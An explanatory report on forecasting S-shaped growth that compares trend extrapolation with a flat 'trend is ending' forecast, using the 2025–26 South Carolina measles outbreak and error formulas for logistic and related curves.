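# Extrapolating a Trend or Predicting Its End: How Both Rules Fail on S-Shaped Growth

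## Exponential growth, S-curves and two simple forecasting rules

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Epidemics, populations and sales of new products often begin this way, but none of them can continue to do so forever, because they run out of people to infect, food or buyers. Many slow down gradually and level off, so a graph of the total looks like a stretched letter S. Anyone forecasting such a quantity while it is still rising must assume either that the recent growth will continue or that the growth is about to end.

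A measles outbreak in the north-west of South Carolina, which health officials announced in October 2025, shows the choice on a small scale. On Tuesday 13 January, the South Carolina Department of Public Health (2026) put the total at 434 cases. A week earlier it had reported 211, so the total had multiplied by 2.06 in seven days. Suppose two forecasters had to predict that Tuesday what the total would be a week later. One expects it to multiply by 2.06 again and predicts 893. The other thinks the surge is over and predicts 434. ABC News' *At least 88 new measles cases confirmed in South Carolina* (2026) gave the actual total as 646, so the first forecast was 247 cases too high and the second was 212 too low. For 27 January, two weeks ahead, the same reasoning gives 1,836 and 434, and the count that day was 789.

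The news on 13 January gave little support to the forecaster who expected the outbreak to end. That day the state epidemiologist, Linda Bell, warned that the virus was spreading in more and more community settings, according to Healthbeat's (2026) timeline of the outbreak. January accounted for 671 of the 847 cases recorded by the 30th, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *South Carolina tops 800 measles cases in last update of January* (2026). But the number of new cases per week had already peaked. The last case came in on 15 March, and the final total was 997, according to the South Carolina Department of Public Health's *DPH Announces End to Measles Outbreak in Upstate at 997 Cases* (2026).

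| Tuesday | Total cases | Added in the week | Growth factor over the week | Share of the final 997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December | 176 | 23 | 1.15 | 18% |
| 6 January | 211 | 35 | 1.20 | 21% |
| 13 January | 434 | 223 | 2.06 | 44% |
| 20 January | 646 | 212 | 1.49 | 65% |
| 27 January | 789 | 143 | 1.22 | 79% |
| 3 February | 876 | 87 | 1.11 | 88% |
| 10 February | 933 | 57 | 1.07 | 94% |

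### Doubling times, logarithmic scales and S-curves

The growth factor in the table is the new total divided by the old one. If it stays constant, growth is exponential and the series takes a fixed time to double, called the doubling time. For a growth factor g per period, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln g periods, where ln is the natural logarithm. A weekly factor of 2.06 means a doubling time of just under seven days. At the previous week's factor of 1.20, doubling would have taken nearly four weeks.

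Exponential growth is easiest to see on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 4,000 to 8,000. An exponential curve, which keeps getting steeper on an ordinary scale, becomes a straight line on this one, and its slope is the growth rate. If the line starts to flatten, the growth factor is falling, even if the quantity is still growing by a larger amount each week.

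An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts close to zero and rises faster and faster until its inflection point, where growth per period is largest. It then rises more and more slowly towards a limit, the ceiling L. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) uses roughly this definition. The share of the ceiling, p, is the current level divided by L and measures how far along the curve a series has come.

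In South Carolina the ceiling was 997 cases. The fastest growth came between 13 and 16 January, when the department added 124 cases in three days, taking the total from 434 to 558, past half of the ceiling. The series is not a clean S-curve, because its growth factor jumped from 1.20 to 2.06 in early January, after a Christmas break when, according to Healthbeat, closed schools had kept investigators from tracing contacts. Nobody could have filled in the last column of the table in January, since it needs the final total.

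### The logistic equation

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve. Pierre François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician, published its equation in 1838 as a model of population growth. In modern notation it reads

y' = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the current level, say the number of people infected so far, and y' is how fast it is rising, say in cases per week. L is the ceiling. The constant k is the growth rate at the start, when y is tiny compared with L. Since y/L is the share of the ceiling reached so far, p, the bracket is the share that is left, 1 − p.

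Without the bracket, the equation would be y' = ky, whose solutions are exponentials. Sandberg and colleagues explain that a logistic curve looks exponential at first because the bracket is close to 1 while p is close to zero. As p rises, the bracket shrinks, reaching zero at the ceiling. The solution to the full equation is y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where t is time and t₀ is the time of the inflection point.

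For example, in an outbreak with a ceiling of 1,000 cases and a growth rate of k = 0.7 per week, cases double about once a week at the start.

- At 10 cases the bracket is 0.99, and the outbreak is growing at a rate of 7 cases a week.
- At 100 cases it is growing by 63 a week.
- At 500 cases the growth rate has fallen by half, from 0.7 to 0.35, yet the outbreak is growing by 175 cases a week, the most it ever will.
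- At 900 cases the growth rate is down to 0.07, and the outbreak is back to 63 a week.

Absolute growth in the example peaks at 500 because logistic growth is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. A logistic curve therefore always has its inflection point at half the ceiling. Other S-curves can have it elsewhere, and the Gompertz curve, a common alternative, has it at about 37% of the ceiling.

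"Growth is slowing" can therefore mean that the growth rate is falling or that absolute growth is falling. On a logistic curve, the growth rate, k(1 − p), falls from the first day, while absolute growth rises until the midpoint. So at 30% of the ceiling, one person can truthfully report that growth is slowing and another that it is speeding up.

Stuart Armstrong's *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* uses an epidemic to explain why growth should slow in proportion to p. It assumes that everyone has the same number of friends, drawn at random from the population, and meets them equally often. Early on, nearly every friend an infected person meets can still catch the disease. Once half the population has had it, only half of those friends can, so each infected person passes it on half as often and the growth rate is half its early value. The same reasoning applies to a product that spreads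 by word of mouth. When half of all possible customers own one, half of the recommendations reach people who have already bought it.

Armstrong calls these assumptions very unrealistic, and they did not hold in South Carolina. The virus spread mainly among unvaccinated people rather than through the whole population. Of the 997 people who fell ill, 932 were unvaccinated, in a county where about 90% of school-age children had all their shots. Hundreds of exposed people quarantined at home. Healthbeat also reports that measles vaccinations in Spartanburg County, where the outbreak was centred, were 162% higher in January than a year before. Vaccination and quarantine were therefore lowering the ceiling on total cases while the total was still rising. The case counts alone do not show how much of the slowdown came from vaccination, quarantine or the virus running out of unvaccinated households.

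### The two rules

A forecaster using the extrapolation rule always predicts that the latest growth factor will repeat. If the current level is y and the latest growth factor is g, the forecast for h periods ahead is y × gʰ, where h is called the lead time.

Under the break rule, the forecaster always predicts that the trend is about to end. In the rule's simplest form, the forecast at every lead time is the current level, y.

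Few real forecasters are this rigid. The rules are useful because they leave no room for judgment, so anyone can work out what each would have predicted on any past date and compare it with what happened.

People easily confuse the extrapolation rule with the more cautious habit of repeating the last absolute increase. On 13 January the total had just grown by 223 to 434. Adding another 223 gives 657 for the following week, which was off by 11 cases. This method forecasts a slowdown, because going from 434 to 657 is a growth factor of 1.51, well below the previous week's 2.06, and adding another 223 would lower the factor to 1.34. It did well here because the absolute growth of an S-curve barely changes from one period to the next near an inflection point. A week earlier it would have given 246, when the true figure was 434.

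A milder version of the break rule predicts that growth will start to slow now, not that it will stop. People use "the trend is ending" for both forecasts. A forecaster who said on 13 January that growth would start to slow was right, since the growth factor dropped to 1.49 the next week and never recovered. One who said that growth would stop missed 563 cases, more than half of the whole outbreak. On a logistic curve at its midpoint, the level still has to double. The milder forecast is more sensible, but it is incomplete until the forecaster adds how fast growth will slow, which requires an estimate of the ceiling or something equivalent.

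The two rules can also miss in the same direction. On 6 January, the extrapolation rule would have forecast 253 for the following week and the break rule 211, but the actual count was 434. A trend break, a lasting change in the growth rate of a series, can go upward as well as downward, and neither rule allows for an upward break. On a pure logistic curve, the growth factor only falls, so before the ceiling the extrapolation rule is always too high and the break rule always too low, by amounts that depend on where the series is on the curve.

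### The dispute over exponentials that must end

In September 2025, users of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, argued over a post claiming that all exponentials are eventually S-curves. Its author was tired of charts, mostly about AI, in which a line rises until it leaves the page. The author argued that growth depends on something, such as energy, materials or untapped efficiency, and ends when that runs out. The author therefore considered any model that leaves out the end wrong, and thought modellers who decline to guess where the end lies were avoiding the part of their job where they could be proved wrong. The author did not claim that the end was near, and thought humanity's growth so far was tiny compared with what is physically possible.

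Several readers replied that an exponential is a useful local model. Engineers treat a spring's force as proportional to its stretch, which is false near the breaking point but very useful otherwise. Nobody calculating the path of a baseball corrects for gravity getting weaker with height. These readers said that if a forecaster has no information about where growth will bend, drawing a bend adds a made-up number to the chart. One of them said people usually go wrong by drawing the S-curve with the present at the halfway point, which leaves room for only one more doubling, when the series may be at 1% of its ceiling and still able to grow a hundredfold.

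The reader who had brought up baseball then noticed a flaw in the comparison. Gravity pulls the ball back to where the simple formula holds, whereas exponential growth quickly carries a series away from where the exponential model holds. If something doubles every week, making the ceiling a thousand times higher delays reaching it by only about ten weeks. So not knowing the ceiling is less of an excuse than it seems, at least for forecasts many doublings ahead.

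Scott Alexander took the readers' side in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten. He grants that every exponential ends, using epidemics as his first example, but denies that it has to happen "at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". He also discusses how long a trend should be expected to last, given its age. His history of the airspeed record shows another difficulty, which the LessWrong author had also raised. When propeller aircraft reached their limit, jets took over, and the record kept climbing until it stalled at about 3,500 km/h. Whether "the trend" ended with the propeller depends on whether the forecaster was predicting the speed of propeller aircraft or the overall record.

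Much of this is less of a disagreement than it sounds. Growth must end, but that doesn't establish when, so it can't justify using the break rule in any particular week. Often nobody knows when growth will end, but this is no reason to keep multiplying by 2.06 for another ten weeks, which would have forecast more than half a million measles cases in South Carolina by late March. One LessWrong reader who defended fitting exponentials had also bet $250 that the length of the tasks AI systems can do would grow more slowly than exponentially. The reader based the bet on reasons specific to AI, without fitting an S-curve.

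The LessWrong post also gives the example of someone who predicts being alive tomorrow because they have been alive every day so far, a model that will certainly fail one day. The prediction is still excellent for tomorrow, though worthless for a hundred years from now, and it is better at age 20 than at 95. The accuracy of growth forecasts also depends on lead time and on how far along the series is.

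Stage and lead time can both be measured in units that suit any logistic curve. Stage is the current level as a share of the ceiling. Lead time is better counted in initial doublings than in weeks or years, because a week is long for a virus that doubles in a week and very short for a technology that doubles in two years. An initial doubling is the time the curve takes to double at its early, unslowed rate, which is ln 2 / k. In these units, every logistic curve has the same shape. The evidence then has to show at which stage and lead time each rule fails.

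## What each rule gets wrong on a known S-curve

On a logistic curve without noise, each rule's error depends only on p, the share of the ceiling already reached, and n, the lead time in initial doublings. The algebra below is this report's own and treats p as known. Forecasters can rarely do this, because early data seldom show where the ceiling lies.

### A ratio that never slows down

The growth factor of a logistic curve changes constantly, which makes it awkward to calculate with. The ratio of the amount reached to the amount left, y/(L − y) = p/(1 − p), is easier to work with. Substituting the logistic solution for y gives e^(k(t − t₀)), a pure exponential.

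*Electricity in international comparison* (Kleidon, Lesch and Conser, 2025) uses the ratio of a technology's market share to the rest of the market to find trends in power generation between 2000 and 2024. On a logarithmic scale, the share bends as it nears saturation, but the ratio stays on a straight line. The paper found that combined solar and wind power followed this pattern in Germany, the EU, the United States, China and India.

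The South Carolina measles outbreak also comes close to it, at least from mid-January. With the final total of 997 as the ceiling, the ratio of cases so far to cases still to come was 0.77 on 13 January. On the next four Tuesdays it was 1.84, 3.79, 7.24 and 14.6. The ratio roughly doubled every week, so a week was about one initial doubling.

Now let z = 2ⁿ, so that z is 2 for a forecast one initial doubling ahead and 16 for a forecast four ahead. Over the lead time, the ratio p/(1 − p) multiplies by z. One lead time ago it was smaller by the same factor. A ratio r corresponds to a share of r/(1 + r), which gives the position of the series at both dates:

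share one lead time ago = p / (z − (z − 1)p)

share one lead time from now = zp / (1 + (z − 1)p)

### How far the extrapolation rule overshoots

Suppose the forecaster measures recent growth over a period as long as the lead time, so that a forecast for four weeks ahead uses the growth of the last four weeks. Dividing today's share by the earlier one gives the latest growth factor, g. Dividing the later share by today's gives the next growth factor, f, which the forecaster is trying to predict:

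g = z − (z − 1)p

f = z / (1 + (z − 1)p)

The extrapolation rule multiplies today's level by g, when the level will in fact multiply by f. The forecast is therefore too high by a factor of g/f, and multiplying out the brackets gives

predicted/actual = 1 + p(1 − p)(z − 1)²/z

The case of one doubling at the midpoint is easy to check by hand. The ratio p/(1 − p) is ½ one doubling before the midpoint, 1 at the midpoint and 2 one doubling after it, so the shares are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The level grows by half between the first two points. Growing by half again would take it to 3/4, 12.5% more than the actual 2/3.

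Everything after the 1 in the formula is positive below the ceiling, so the extrapolation rule always overshoots. The overshoot is largest at the inflection point, p = ½, where it is 12.5% for a forecast one doubling ahead, 56% for two and 352% for four. At long lead times, each further doubling roughly doubles the error, without limit. The forecast exceeds the ceiling itself when p is above 1/(z − 1), which is 7% of the ceiling for a forecast four doublings ahead.

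The error is the same at 95% of the ceiling as at 5%, even though the series has nearly stopped growing by 95%, because the look-back period still includes earlier, faster growth. Four doublings before it reached 95%, the series was at 54%, so the forecaster projects another 75% growth when there is almost no room left.

### How far the break rule undershoots

The break rule keeps today's level, so it misses all the growth to come:

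actual/predicted = z / (1 + (z − 1)p)

At the very start of the curve this is close to z, because the series is still growing exponentially and the forecaster has assumed no growth. Near the ceiling it is close to 1. The error cannot exceed 1/p at any lead time, since the series cannot pass its ceiling. For example, a flat forecast made at 25% of the ceiling is too low by at most a factor of four.

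Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* calls this flat forecast the random walk model without drift, or "naive model", and recommends it as a benchmark for more complicated methods. Its example is the daily exchange rate between the dollar and the euro, which is about equally likely to go up or down, so the forecast is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A logistic curve only goes up, so a flat forecast of it is always too low.

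The table gives the factor by which each rule is off. The extrapolation rule overestimates, and the break rule underestimates.

| Share of the ceiling | Extrapolation, 1 doubling ahead | Break rule, 1 doubling ahead | Extrapolation, 4 doublings ahead | Break rule, 4 doublings ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.90 | 1.67 | 9.14 |
| 25% | 1.09 | 1.60 | 3.64 | 3.37 |
| 50% | 1.13 | 1.33 | 4.52 | 1.88 |
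| 75% | 1.09 | 1.14 | 3.64 | 1.31 |
| 95% | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 1.05 |

The second row shows a forecast made at 250 cases in an outbreak that doubles weekly at first and has a ceiling of 1,000. Four weeks later there are 842 cases. The extrapolation rule predicts 3,063 and the break rule predicts 250.

### Where the two errors are equal

The table compares overshoots and undershoots by ratio, so a forecast of twice the actual figure is as wrong as a forecast of half of it. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) lists one such measure, the absolute value of ln(predicted/actual), which doesn't change if the two numbers are swapped. *Ratio-based Loss Functions* (2026) gives another, r + 1/r − 2, where r is the ratio of the two numbers. It equals 0.5 whether the forecast is double or half the actual figure. Both measures rise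 as the ratio moves away from 1, so they always rank forecasts in the same order.

The extrapolation rule is off by a factor of g/f and the break rule by a factor of f, so the extrapolation rule is closer when f² is greater than g. This holds for any rising series, logistic or not, on which the extrapolation rule overshoots. If a series has just quadrupled, for example, the extrapolation rule is closer if the series then more than doubles.

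On a logistic curve, the condition f² = g can be solved for p. Writing q for 1 + (z − 1)p turns it into q²(z + 1 − q) = z², which factors as (q − z)(q² − q − z) = 0. The root q = z is the ceiling itself, where neither rule makes any error. The positive root of the other bracket gives the share at which the two rules are equally wrong:

p* = (√(1 + 4z) − 1) / (2(z − 1))

Below p* the extrapolation rule is closer, and above it the break rule is.

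| Lead time in initial doublings | Largest overshoot of the extrapolation rule | Break rule closer from (errors as ratios) | Break rule closer from (errors in units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | never | never |
| 2 | 56% | 52% of the ceiling | 33% |
| 3 | 153% | 34% | 14% |
| 4 | 352% | 24% | 7% |

So for lead times of up to one initial doubling, the extrapolation rule never does worse than the break rule, even just below the ceiling. Near the ceiling of a logistic curve, the remaining gap and the increases both shrink by a factor of z over each lead time. With z = 2, a rise of 2 units is followed by a rise of 1. The extrapolation rule predicts 2 and the break rule predicts 0, so both are off by 1. With z = 4, a rise of 4 is followed by a rise of 1, so the extrapolation rule is off by 3 and the break rule by 1.

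At long lead times, p* is roughly 1/√z. For a lead time of ten doublings, p* is 3%, and a series at 3% of its ceiling is five doublings from its midpoint. The break rule therefore becomes the better choice when the midpoint is due about halfway through the forecast period, even though growth still looks almost perfectly exponential when the forecast is made.

The last column of the second table measures errors in units, such as cases, instead of ratios. By this measure, the two rules are equally wrong at p = 1/(z − 1), where the extrapolated forecast reaches the ceiling. Percentage errors give the same result, since both forecasts are for the same actual figure. Both measures favour the break rule, because a forecast that is too low can never be more than 100% off, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. For four doublings, the rules are equally wrong at p = 24% when errors are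 measured as ratios, but at p = 7% when they are measured in units. For one doubling, the two measures give the same value of p. Any claim that one rule beats the other therefore depends partly on how errors are measured.

The South Carolina outbreak is a rough test of both rules. On 27 January it had reached 79% of its final size. For one week ahead, extrapolating the previous week's growth gave 964 cases, and the break rule gave 789. The actual count was 876, so the rules were off by factors of 1.10 and 1.11. For two weeks ahead, about two doubling times at the initial growth rate, extrapolating the previous two weeks' growth gave 1,434 cases, and the break rule again gave 789. The actual count was 933, so the extrapolation rule was off by a factor of 1.54 and the break rule by 1.18.

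The formulas give 1.08 and 1.12 for one week ahead, and 1.37 and 1.19 for two. The extrapolation rule did worse than its formula at two weeks because the outbreak was not quite logistic. Between 13 and 27 January, the ratio of past to future cases grew by a factor of 4.9 instead of 4.

### Repeating the last increase, or assuming the halfway point

The random walk model with drift, which Duke University also describes, is close to the habit of repeating the last absolute increase, except that it adds a constant average step. On a logistic curve, the next increase divided by the last one is

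(z − (z − 1)p) / (1 + (z − 1)p)

This is above 1 before the midpoint, exactly 1 at the midpoint and below 1 afterwards, so repeating the last increase gives a forecast that is too low on the first half of the curve and too high on the second. Four doublings ahead, the forecast is too low by a factor of 4.7 at 5% of the ceiling and too high by a factor of 1.4 at 75%. At the midpoint it is exactly right at every lead time, which is why it did so well in South Carolina on 13 January. But repeating the last increase does worse than the extrapolation rule at 5% of the ceiling, and worse than the break rule at 95%, four doublings ahead.

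Another common forecast assumes that growth is at its halfway point and puts the ceiling at twice the current level. A reader criticised this forecast in the LessWrong discussion of *all exponentials are eventually s curves*. If p is the current level as a fraction of the true ceiling, the predicted ceiling is 2p times the true one, so the forecast is too low before the midpoint, correct at it and too high after it. The predicted ceiling is a tenth of the true ceiling when growth has reached 5% of it, and almost twice the true ceiling when growth has reached 95%.

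Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. They consider this in a sense a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing about the ceiling's scale. But because true ceilings often turn out far higher, they suggest treating an estimate made before the inflection point as a lower bound. That advice assumes growth slows at least in proportion to the level, as it does on a logistic curve. If most of the slowing comes early, they would treat the estimate as an upper bound.

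A wrong ceiling causes less error at short lead times. Suppose a series is at 5% of its true ceiling, and a forecaster knows its current growth rate but believes it is at the midpoint. After one initial doubling time, the forecaster expects the level to have multiplied by 1.58, but it has multiplied by 1.90. After four, the forecaster expects 1.99 and the true multiple is 9.14. Plain extrapolation is closer both times, with forecasts of 1.95 and 15.25. This early in the curve, a forecaster with the right kind of curve and the wrong ceiling can do worse than one who ignores the ceiling.

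### Other S-shapes

The threshold of one initial doubling belongs to the logistic curve. Other S-curves slow down earlier, later or more suddenly, and the threshold moves with the shape. The Richards family of curves makes this easy to work out. Its equation is

y' = k(1 − (y/L)^β)y

*Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* uses such equations to model tumour growth and notes that β = 1 gives the logistic curve and that the Gompertz curve is the limit as β approaches zero. The position of the inflection point also depends on β. *A general Richards family growth curve fit in European livestock* uses this flexibility to fit the body weights of farm animals, letting the fastest growth come at different shares of adult weight.

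On a Richards curve, the share raised to the power β follows a logistic curve whose initial growth rate is βk. All the error formulas therefore still hold if p^β replaces p, z^β replaces z, and the resulting factor is raised to the power 1/β. The extrapolation rule is then never the worse of the two rules for lead times of up to 1/β initial doublings.

With β = 2, growth stays close to exponential for longer and then slows more abruptly. The safe lead time for extrapolation falls to half a doubling. One doubling ahead, the overshoot reaches 25%, twice the logistic figure, and the break rule is more accurate once the curve reaches 72% of the ceiling. The largest overshoot comes at 71%, well after the inflection point at 58%. The two coincide on a logistic curve because that curve is symmetric.

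Sandberg and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a curve that grows as a pure exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. An exponential forecast one doubling ahead is exact until the series reaches 25% of the ceiling, because the whole forecast period is still exponential. The overshoot then grows to 42% when the series is at about 70%, and a forecaster could not have estimated the size of that error from the earlier exact forecasts. Even at this short lead time, a flat forecast becomes more accurate once the series is a little over 60% of the ceiling.

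The Gompertz curve behaves quite differently. Tjørve and Tjørve (2017), in *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*, give its equation in logarithmic form as

ln y = ln L − e^(−c(t − t₀))

where c sets how fast growth slows. The gap between the level and the ceiling, measured in logarithms, shrinks by the same proportion in every period. Suppose that it halves over the lead time. A series at 1% of its ceiling then climbs to 10%, and one lead time ago it was at 0.01%. It has just grown a hundredfold, so the extrapolation rule predicts 100% of the ceiling and the break rule 1%. Both are off by a factor of ten. A series at 25% goes to 50% and was at 6.25%. The extrapolation rule again predicts 100%, and both rules are off by a factor of two.

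On a Gompertz curve, which rule is closer depends on the lead time, not the stage of growth. The extrapolation rule is closer if the lead time is shorter than the time the logarithmic gap takes to halve, and the break rule is closer at longer lead times. The stage does affect the size of the errors. The extrapolation rule's errors are largest at the very beginning, which is where they are smallest on a logistic curve.

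The Gompertz curve also has no initial doubling time to use as a unit, because its relative growth rate rises without limit as the level approaches zero. The tumour study's experiments did not show this behaviour, so the study also includes a version with a capped growth rate. That version grows exponentially up to about 37% of the ceiling.

New products raise a related problem at the start of the curve. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey models descended from one that Frank Bass published in 1969. In the Bass model, some people buy a product without being influenced by earlier buyers, at a rate a, and others imitate earlier buyers, at a rate b. If F is the share of eventual buyers who already have the product, then

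F' = (1 − F)(a + bF)

When a = 0, this is the logistic equation. When a is above zero, growth is fastest below half the ceiling, at ½ − a/(2b) of it, and sales peak at time (ln b − ln a)/(a + b).

The larger difference for a forecaster is in the first years. With illustrative values of a = 0.03 and b = 0.4 per year, the product reaches 3.6% of its eventual buyers after one year, 8.7% after two and 15.5% after three. A forecaster who extrapolates the 2.4-fold growth between years one and two predicts 20.9% for year three, which is 35% too high. On a logistic curve with the same imitation rate, the same extrapolation from 8.7% of the ceiling would overshoot by about 1%. The early growth factor is high mostly because the product started with no buyers.

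A ceiling can also rise during the forecast. Kleidon and colleagues point out that total electricity generation grew from about 600 to over 2,000 terawatt-hours a year in India between 2000 and 2024, and from just over 1,000 to over 10,000 in China, so the market that solar and wind power could fill kept growing. If a technology's share of the market follows a logistic curve while the market grows by a steady factor, that factor is part of both the last growth factor and the next one. It therefore cancels out of g/f, and the extrapolation rule's error stays the same. The break rule misses the growth of both the market and the share. In China, missing the market's growth alone would have made a flat forecast from 2000 to 2024 almost ten times too low.

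### Noise and the choice of look-back period

Noise affects the extrapolation rule more than the break rule. A latest count that is 5% too high raises the break rule's flat forecast by 5%. It raises the extrapolated forecast by about 10%, because extrapolation uses the latest count both as the starting level and in the growth factor. When the errors in the two counts are independent and similar in relative size, they typically add about 2.2 times as much error to an extrapolated forecast as to a flat one.

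Measurement error sets a minimum lead time for the extrapolation rule to be better. Early on a logistic curve, its mean squared error in logarithms is smaller than the other rule's only if growth over the lead time exceeds roughly twice the typical measurement error. If counts are typically 10% off, the series has to grow by about 20%, which takes 0.3 of the initial doubling time. Over shorter periods, most of the extrapolated growth may be measurement error. Sandberg and colleagues add that noise of a fixed absolute size distorts growth rates more than noise proportional to the level. For example, a miscount of ten cases matters much more at 50 cases than at 500.

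The results also depend on the look-back period. A forecaster who measures growth over a very short period and compounds it over the lead time uses a more recent growth rate, and so overshoots less. As the look-back approaches zero, predicted/actual approaches (1 + (z − 1)p)/z^p. For a forecast made at the midpoint, four doublings ahead, this ratio is 2.1 instead of 4.5. With such a short look-back, the extrapolation rule is never less accurate than the break rule at two doublings. The break rule becomes more accurate only from 66% of the ceiling at three doublings (instead of 34%) and from 39% at four (instead of 24%).

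With noisy data, however, compounding is risky. If a forecaster multiplies the latest count by the weekly growth factor four times, a latest count that is 5% too high makes the four-week forecast 28% too high. A longer look-back averages out noise but includes outdated growth, so a short one suits clean data.

### Upward breaks

All these results assume that the growth factor only falls. When it rises, as it did in South Carolina after 6 January, both rules give forecasts that are too low, but the extrapolation rule is closer because it projects that the growth so far will continue.

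The ceiling can rise just as suddenly, for example when a new technology takes over from one that has reached its limits, as jets did from propellers. If the new ceiling is ten times as high, a series at 90% of the old ceiling is at only 9% of the new one. If the series then follows a logistic curve to the new ceiling, at the same initial growth rate, a flat forecast four initial doubling times ahead is too low by a factor of 6.8, compared with 1.1 if the old ceiling had held.

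## Why early data do not show where the bend will come

The error formulas depend on p, the share of the ceiling already reached. A forecaster can infer p only by spotting where the series leaves its initial exponential. A logistic curve equals its early exponential, L·e^(k(t − t₀)), divided by 1 + e^(k(t − t₀)), which is the same as multiplying the exponential by 1 − p. The curve therefore lies below the exponential by the fraction p, which is 1% at 1% of the ceiling and 10% at 10%.

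When an outbreak that doubles weekly at first and has a ceiling of 1,000 cases reaches 100, unslowed growth would have taken it to 111. At that point, the difference of 11 cases is all that distinguishes it from an outbreak that keeps doubling every week.

Few counts are accurate enough to show where the bend will come. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) reports that when he updated a logistic curve for AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, some of the old figures had changed by up to 80%.

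The forecaster also has to estimate the early exponential from the same counts, and a slightly lower growth rate removes most of the gap between the exponential and the S-curve. Suppose six weekly counts lie exactly on the S-curve, the latest at 100 cases. The best-fitting exponential has a growth rate 2.7% below the true early rate, and the latest count is only 2% below that exponential. The table repeats this calculation for later stages. The last column shows how accurate each count must be for the bend to be detectable at two standard errors, if the errors are independent.

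| Share of the ceiling at the latest count | Gap to the true early exponential | Gap to the best-fitting exponential | Largest error per count that still shows the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 25% | 25% | 6% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 11% | 10% |

With counts that are typically 10% off, six weeks of data show the bend only at the midpoint. More data help, but at 10% of the ceiling the forecaster would need about 30 times as many counts over the same five weeks. Armstrong accepts in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* that enough points with independent noise will distinguish the two curves. But errors in a running total are rarely independent, since a case that officials miss this week is usually missing from next week's total too.

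Without any noise, three points would be enough, because a logistic curve has three unknowns. For three equally spaced counts with reciprocals u₁, u₂ and u₃, the ceiling follows from

1/L = (u₁u₃ − u₂²) / (u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂)

The last three counts in the example are 27.03, 52.63 and 100, and the formula gives a ceiling of exactly 1,000. Rounding the counts to whole cases (27, 53 and 100) lowers the estimate to 647. If the first two counts are exact and the third is 95 instead of 100, the formula gives 335. If the third is 103, it gives no ceiling. Data like these rule out a ceiling of 150 but not one of a million.

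### The growth rate shows first and the ceiling later

The proportional growth rate of a logistic curve is k(1 − p), where p = y/L is the current level y as a share of the ceiling L. Raising k by 1% raises the growth rate by 1% at every stage. Raising L by 1%, with y unchanged, raises it by p/(1 − p) per cent, which is 0.05% when the series is at 5% of its ceiling, 1% at the midpoint and 19% at 95%. Early data therefore constrain k but barely constrain L, while late data do the opposite. Sandberg and colleagues describe this reversal around the inflection point.

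The level of the series behaves similarly. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* gives formulas for how the logistic solution responds to each parameter. They imply that once a series has grown far beyond its starting value, a 10% higher ceiling raises its level by about 10% times p, the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. For a series at 5% of its ceiling, the level rises by about half a per cent.

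*Trying to fit a logistic curve*, a blog post, discusses data from before the inflection point. One reader of the post tried fitting 15 such points and found that the uncertainty stayed very wide. As the reader added points, the estimate of the growth parameter approached the true value.

Sandberg and colleagues tested how much knowing the growth rate k in advance improves estimates of the ceiling L. In each of 500 runs, they estimated L from five noisy points on a curve whose true ceiling was 1. The mean estimate was 0.88 with k unknown and 1.04 with k known, so knowing k reduced the error in the mean estimate from 0.12 to 0.04.

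These averages make the five points look more informative than they were. The method started by treating all ceilings between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The middle of that range is 1, which was the true ceiling in all 500 runs, so ignoring the data and reporting the middle would have given exactly the right answer every time. A harder test would have put the true ceiling near the edge of the range, for example at 1.8. The method could never have found a true ceiling of 5, because 5 is outside the range.

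Early data do tie the ceiling to the date of the bend. They determine the initial exponential curve, and therefore the product L·e^(−kt₀), so a higher ceiling L requires a later inflection point t₀. If the ceiling is ten times higher, the inflection point comes later by 3.3 of the initial doubling times. A forecaster who is very unsure about the final size of an outbreak may therefore still have a usable range for the date of its peak.

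*Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) found a similar difference in a standard epidemic model. It measured how much a researcher can expect to learn about eight summary statistics from data on how many people are infected. Even though the researcher was using the right model, the data often determined the final size poorly. They determined the timing of the peak and the initial growth rate better.

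### Different curves with the same beginning

All of this assumes that the curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues write the general case as

y' = k·H·y

where H is a damping function that starts near 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. The logistic curve has H = 1 − y/L. Armstrong's post plots curves with several different damping functions, all starting from the same level with the same slope. They look alike at first and then level off at very different times and heights.

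The worst case for a forecaster is the curve that stays exponential up to half its ceiling, which belongs to the family

H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Below half the ceiling L, H is exactly 1 and L drops out of the equation. An outbreak with a ceiling of 1,000 and one with a ceiling of a million therefore produce identical counts up to 500 cases, and even perfect data from that period cannot distinguish them. At 499 cases, the smaller outbreak is about to slow down, while the larger one will keep growing exponentially for about ten more doublings.

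A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine it, and practically identifiable if a realistic amount of noisy data would. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* shows that all the parameters of a generalised logistic model, including its ceiling, are structurally identifiable. Perfect data would therefore determine the ceiling of a logistic curve, but realistic data rarely do before the midpoint. In the family above, even perfect data would not determine the ceiling until the series is halfway to it.

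Real-world growth can slow abruptly and late. Armstrong gives the example of a new technology whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If most people behave differently and hear about products in other ways, sales to enthusiasts contain no information about when the majority will stop buying. The same goes for an epidemic that ends because a government closes schools at some level of hospital crowding.

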